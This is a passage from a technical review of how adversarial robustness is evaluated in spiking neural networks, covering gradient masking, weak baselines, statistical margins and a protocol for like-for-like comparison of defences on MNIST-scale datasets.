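Noise also disturbs the gradient, which could reduce BIM's advantage over FGSM. Suppose the gradient has the right sign for 60% of pixels at each step. FGSM moves each pixel by 0.1, which gives an average movement of 0.02 in the harmful direction. BIM takes 15 steps of 0.01, and although many cancel, the average harmful movement is still about 0.03, so BIM should keep a small advantage. But FGSM leaves a typical pixel 0.1 from its original value, compared with about 0.05 for BIM. Most of this larger disturbance is random, but it could still cause extra mistakes in a network with 50 hidden neurons.

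One could check whether that happened with little compute by moving every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random and measuring accuracy. If accuracy also falls to between 80% and 85%, the gradient attacks did little more than add noise.

On the noise-injected network, the similarity of the results under different attacks is more worrying than their order. Accuracy ranges only from 81.4% to 85.2% over the seven attacks, compared with 31.5% to 82.0% on the undefended MNIST network. Full knowledge of the noise-injected network hardly helped the attacker, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

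The defence also made no clear difference under NAttack, the one black-box attack. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.2% on MNIST, within a margin of ±3.3 points, and stayed at 73.0% on Fashion-MNIST. But NAttack barely affected the undefended networks, so it was too weak to show whether the defence helps against black-box attacks.

The 73.0% is also questionable because it is higher than the undefended network's clean accuracy of 72.3%. If the network has no randomness, a valid attack can't raise its accuracy on the same images. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they measured clean accuracy on the 1,000 attacked images. If they used a larger test set, the 0.7-point difference is well within the sampling margin of ±2.8 points.

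The sample may have been smaller than 1,000 images. All seven attack results for the noise-only network on Fashion-MNIST are whole percentages. With 1,000 images, the chance of all seven being whole is about one in ten million, so these results were probably rounded or measured on 100 images. Four of the five NAttack results on Fashion-MNIST are also whole percentages. With 100 images, the margin of error on 73.0% would be almost ±9 points.

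A combination of the two training methods has the same anomaly under a white-box attack. Its clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is 70.6%, but its accuracy under FGSM is 72.1%.

### A better attack on the noise-injected network

Lin and Sengupta's results suggest that an attack can fail because it uses the error signal from a training rule. The rule may work without the network's true gradient, but its error signal gives the attack a poor direction in which to perturb the input.

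They demonstrated this with feedback alignment, a rule that replaces the weights with fixed random matrices when sending the error backwards. They made this replacement in one layer after another of an ordinary network while calculating the attack. FGSM became weaker with each replacement and levelled off after four. Networks trained with such rules had looked more robust than ordinarily trained ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a gesture dataset, but most of the apparent advantage came from the poor attack direction.

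They solved this by copying the trained weights into a network with the same structure and an ordinary backward pass, calculating the attack there, and testing the resulting images on the original network. These attacks worked better than those based on the training rule.

The same could be done with the noise-injected network, since its main description doesn't specify how the attacks calculated gradients through neurons trained without them. An evaluator would copy its weights and noise levels into a network with surrogate gradients and then:

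1. Choose 1,000 images, record the random seeds, and classify each clean image 100 times to find the ones with unstable answers.
2. Switch off the noise, or fix the random draws, and check that BIM now beats FGSM image by image.
3. Switch the noise back on and average the gradient over 10, 30 and 100 draws, with several surrogates and enough steps that doubling them changes nothing.
4. Classify each final image 100 times with new noise and take the most common answer, for both clean and attacked images.

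If accuracy on MNIST then fell from about 83% to near the undefended network's 31.5%, that would mean the original attacks had failed. If it stayed near 83% and gradient-free attacks did no better, the robustness would be much more credible. If BIM beat FGSM only with the noise off, randomness would explain why FGSM had appeared stronger than BIM.

### Weak baselines

Even if the attacks were sound, the weak baseline would exaggerate the defence's benefit. The undefended network of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reached 91.8% clean accuracy on MNIST, while other spiking networks reach 98% to 99%. It made about five times as many errors as Liang and colleagues' fully connected network. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 72.3%, about 15 points below the fully connected spiking networks described earlier.

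The small hidden layer probably accounts for part of this, and the way the network chooses a class may account for more. It uses only the output spikes at the last time step, whereas most spiking networks count spikes over all time steps. Each class therefore scores either 0 or 1, and several classes may often tie.

The budget of 0.1 on MNIST allows a comparison with better baselines:

| MNIST network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
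|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, undefended, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 91.8% | 42.6% | 31.5% |
| Spiking, noise-injected, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 92.3% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Conventional, undefended, Hummel and colleagues | 98.6% | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| Conventional, IBP-trained, Mao and colleagues | 98.9% | at least 98.3% | at least 98.3% |

The noise-injected network scored 51.2 points higher than its own baseline under PGD and 0.5 points higher in clean accuracy. Compared with the undefended conventional network, it scored 7.6 points higher under PGD, but 3.2 points lower under FGSM and 6.3 points lower in clean accuracy. The result in the last row is proven, so it holds for any attack within the budget.

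A convolutional network is not the right baseline for a tiny spiking one, so these differences don't measure the effect of noise injection. But they show that most of the 51.2 points depends on how badly the undefended network performed. A researcher could measure how much depends on this by training a spiking network to 98% accuracy and then applying the method to it.

A baseline can also be too weak when the defended network gets two improvements and the baseline gets neither. Geng and Li's abstract reports a rise from 30.54% to 74.91% on Fashion-MNIST under PGD at 8/255. This compares an ordinary network with one that has both the new neurons and adversarial training. Their full results separate the two:

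| Dataset | Neither | New neurons only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 30.5% | 35.8% | 62.9% | 74.9% |
| SVHN | 0.4% | 3.7% | 17.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.8% | 16.7% |

On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training alone accounts for 32.4 of the 44.4 points. The new neurons add the other 12.0, which is still a substantial improvement and the better measure of Geng and Li's contribution.

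*Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nicholson, 2026) reports a large gain on N-MNIST that also depends on an unusual baseline. Nicholson trained networks with smooth activations, then replaced these with real spikes for testing. Accuracy with real spikes was 65.7% after plain training and 94.7% after training that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. The method reduces a loss of accuracy that the smooth training caused. Ordinary surrogate-gradient training already uses real spikes in the forward pass, and other N-MNIST networks trained that way exceed 98%.

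### Whether rankings carry over

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested the same methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the methods ranked differently on the two datasets. Adding noise to the neurons during ordinary training raised accuracy under PGD by 20.8 points on MNIST but lowered it by 19.1 points on Fashion-MNIST, where clean accuracy also fell sharply. The simplified version of their method was about as good as the full version on MNIST (83.6% and 82.7% under PGD) but 18.6 points worse on Fashion-MNIST. A researcher who tested only on MNIST could have chosen the simplified version because it needs less computation.

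Geng and Li's results are more consistent. The new neurons improved accuracy under white-box PGD on all four datasets, with or without adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gave higher accuracy than the new neurons alone on Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100, but lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The size of the benefit also depends on the attack. Geng and Li made adversarial images on separately trained networks and tested them on the two adversarially trained networks at 32/255. Under PGD, the new neurons added 13.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.0 point on Fashion-MNIST, which is within the sampling margin even for 10,000 images.

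Results on random corruptions were also mixed. In Huang and colleagues' tests, every network with dendritic neurons had a lower average error than the ordinary spiking network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On corrupted images from TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the dendritic network with four branches had a slightly higher average error than the ordinary network, although its error rose less between clean and corrupted images.

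Of the groups compared here, only Liang and colleagues tested a defence on all three small datasets. Its effect on N-MNIST was close to that on MNIST and about twice that on Fashion-MNIST. Because only one defence has results on all three, these papers can't show whether the better of two defences on MNIST would also be better on N-MNIST.

Results that agree across datasets can also be misleading. Lin and Sengupta found the same apparent advantage for random feedback on three datasets because the same flaw weakened the attack each time. A consistent ranking is weak evidence until it has been confirmed with a better attack.

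A defence tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shows how quickly a stronger attack can change the order. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained neurons to keep their potentials away from the firing threshold and added noise to them. They compared this with an earlier method that penalises large gradients, combining both with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, under a version of PGD that targets several wrong classes, the accuracies were:

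| Attack steps | 7 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 16.88% | 13.67% | 9.52% | 7.33% |
| Threshold distance and noise | 21.23% | 16.35% | 10.58% | 7.40% |

The new defence's lead over plain adversarial training shrank from 4.4 points to 0.1. On another architecture, it was 4.5 points ahead after seven steps and 0.9 points behind after 40. Neither result rules out some benefit, and on CIFAR-10 the new defence still led by 7.2 points after 40 steps, down from 21.4 after seven.

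A defence that moves membrane potentials away from the firing threshold shrinks the surrogate gradient, so an attack may need more steps to succeed against it, whether or not adversarial images become rarer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over only three random draws, which may also be too few.

### The case for small datasets, and the case against

Experiments on small datasets take little compute to replicate. Geng and Li needed up to 48 hours on four data-centre GPUs for adversarial training on the CIFAR datasets. Lin and Sengupta used a single consumer GPU and trained every network five times, which few researchers could afford to do with a large model.

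They also make strong attacks practical. Attacking 10,000 images with 1,000 steps and ten restarts takes 100 million gradient calculations. That would take about 42 minutes at the speed Gowal and colleagues reported for ordinary training of a small MNIST network (60,000 images in 1.5 seconds). A spiking network with ten time steps might need ten times as long, and each additional surrogate would multiply the time again. A thorough attack on such a network would still take only hours or days.

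Conventional networks also have the advantage of exact verification. On MNIST, the worst-case errors obtained from proofs and from attacks can match to within one image in 10,000. Researchers can therefore test a new attack on a network whose true worst-case error is known and see how much of that error the attack finds.

The argument against relying on these datasets is that success on them may have little to do with the problem a defence is supposed to solve. Thresholding pixel values removes small perturbations on MNIST but fails on grey images. Large perturbation budgets on MNIST can change the digit itself, and N-MNIST can be classified with little timing information. The best MNIST results also differ by less than the sampling margin. The noise-only network shows that a change that helps on MNIST can be harmful on Fashion-MNIST, even though the two datasets have the same image size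 and number of classes.

The case for testing on these datasets is strongest when the aim is to find failures. A defence that breaks on MNIST under a careful attack has a serious problem, and the test takes little compute. Choosing the best defence for a harder task requires testing on that task, because the rankings above are too unstable to transfer.

### A protocol for like-for-like comparison

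For a fair comparison, every method should use the same architecture, encoding and number of time steps, and the researcher should tune the undefended network until its clean accuracy matches that of similar published networks. The comparison should also include adversarial training as a second baseline. All methods should be given the same amount of computation for training. Nicholson's method, for example, calculates two gradients per update, and he recommends comparing it with a baseline that uses as much computation.

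All clean and attack tests should use the same inputs, preferably all 10,000 test images. If that is too slow, the researcher should draw a random subset once and publish the list. The researcher should then attack each network separately, looking for the worst adversarial images that can be made from those inputs. Huang and colleagues argue that this is unfair because each network then faces a different test set, so they also tried images made on one shared network. But those images favour whichever network is least like the shared one.

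A report should state the units of each perturbation budget. For images, it should give the largest change in either direction, measured on the 0–1 scale before encoding. For event recordings, it should give the type of change, the number of changed events and cells, and the width of the time bins.

The researcher should test every defence with a gradient-free attack and with an attack adapted to that defence, giving each adapted attack the same allowance of steps, restarts, surrogates and tuning time. If the error is still rising when the allowance runs out, the researcher should extend the allowance for all networks. The researcher should also run all the gradient-masking checks. Geng and Li list five checks as passed, but they skipped the random search because their gradient attacks had already worked.

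Papers should report error curves from ε = 0 to a budget at which every network does no better than guessing. A reader can then find the error at another paper's budget, as with the Fashion-MNIST comparison above, and see whether the ranking of two defences changes with the budget.

The last step is to put an interval on the difference. For two networks tested on the same n inputs, let b be the number that only the undefended network gets wrong and c the number that only the defended one gets wrong. The attack-error reduction and its approximate 95% margin are

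R = (b − c) / n

margin = 2√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

With n = 1,000, b = 60 and c = 20, the reduction is 4.0 ± 1.8 points. If the two attack errors were 30% and 26%, the formula for independent samples would give a margin of ±4.0 points, and the same reduction would look like chance.

This interval accounts for the choice of images but not for random variation between training runs. To include that variation, the researcher should train each method at least five times, attack every network, and calculate R for each pair of runs. With five pairs, the 95% margin on the average reduction is about 2.8·s/√5, where s is the standard deviation of the five reductions. For example, reductions of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14 points give an average of 11.2 ± 2.4 points.
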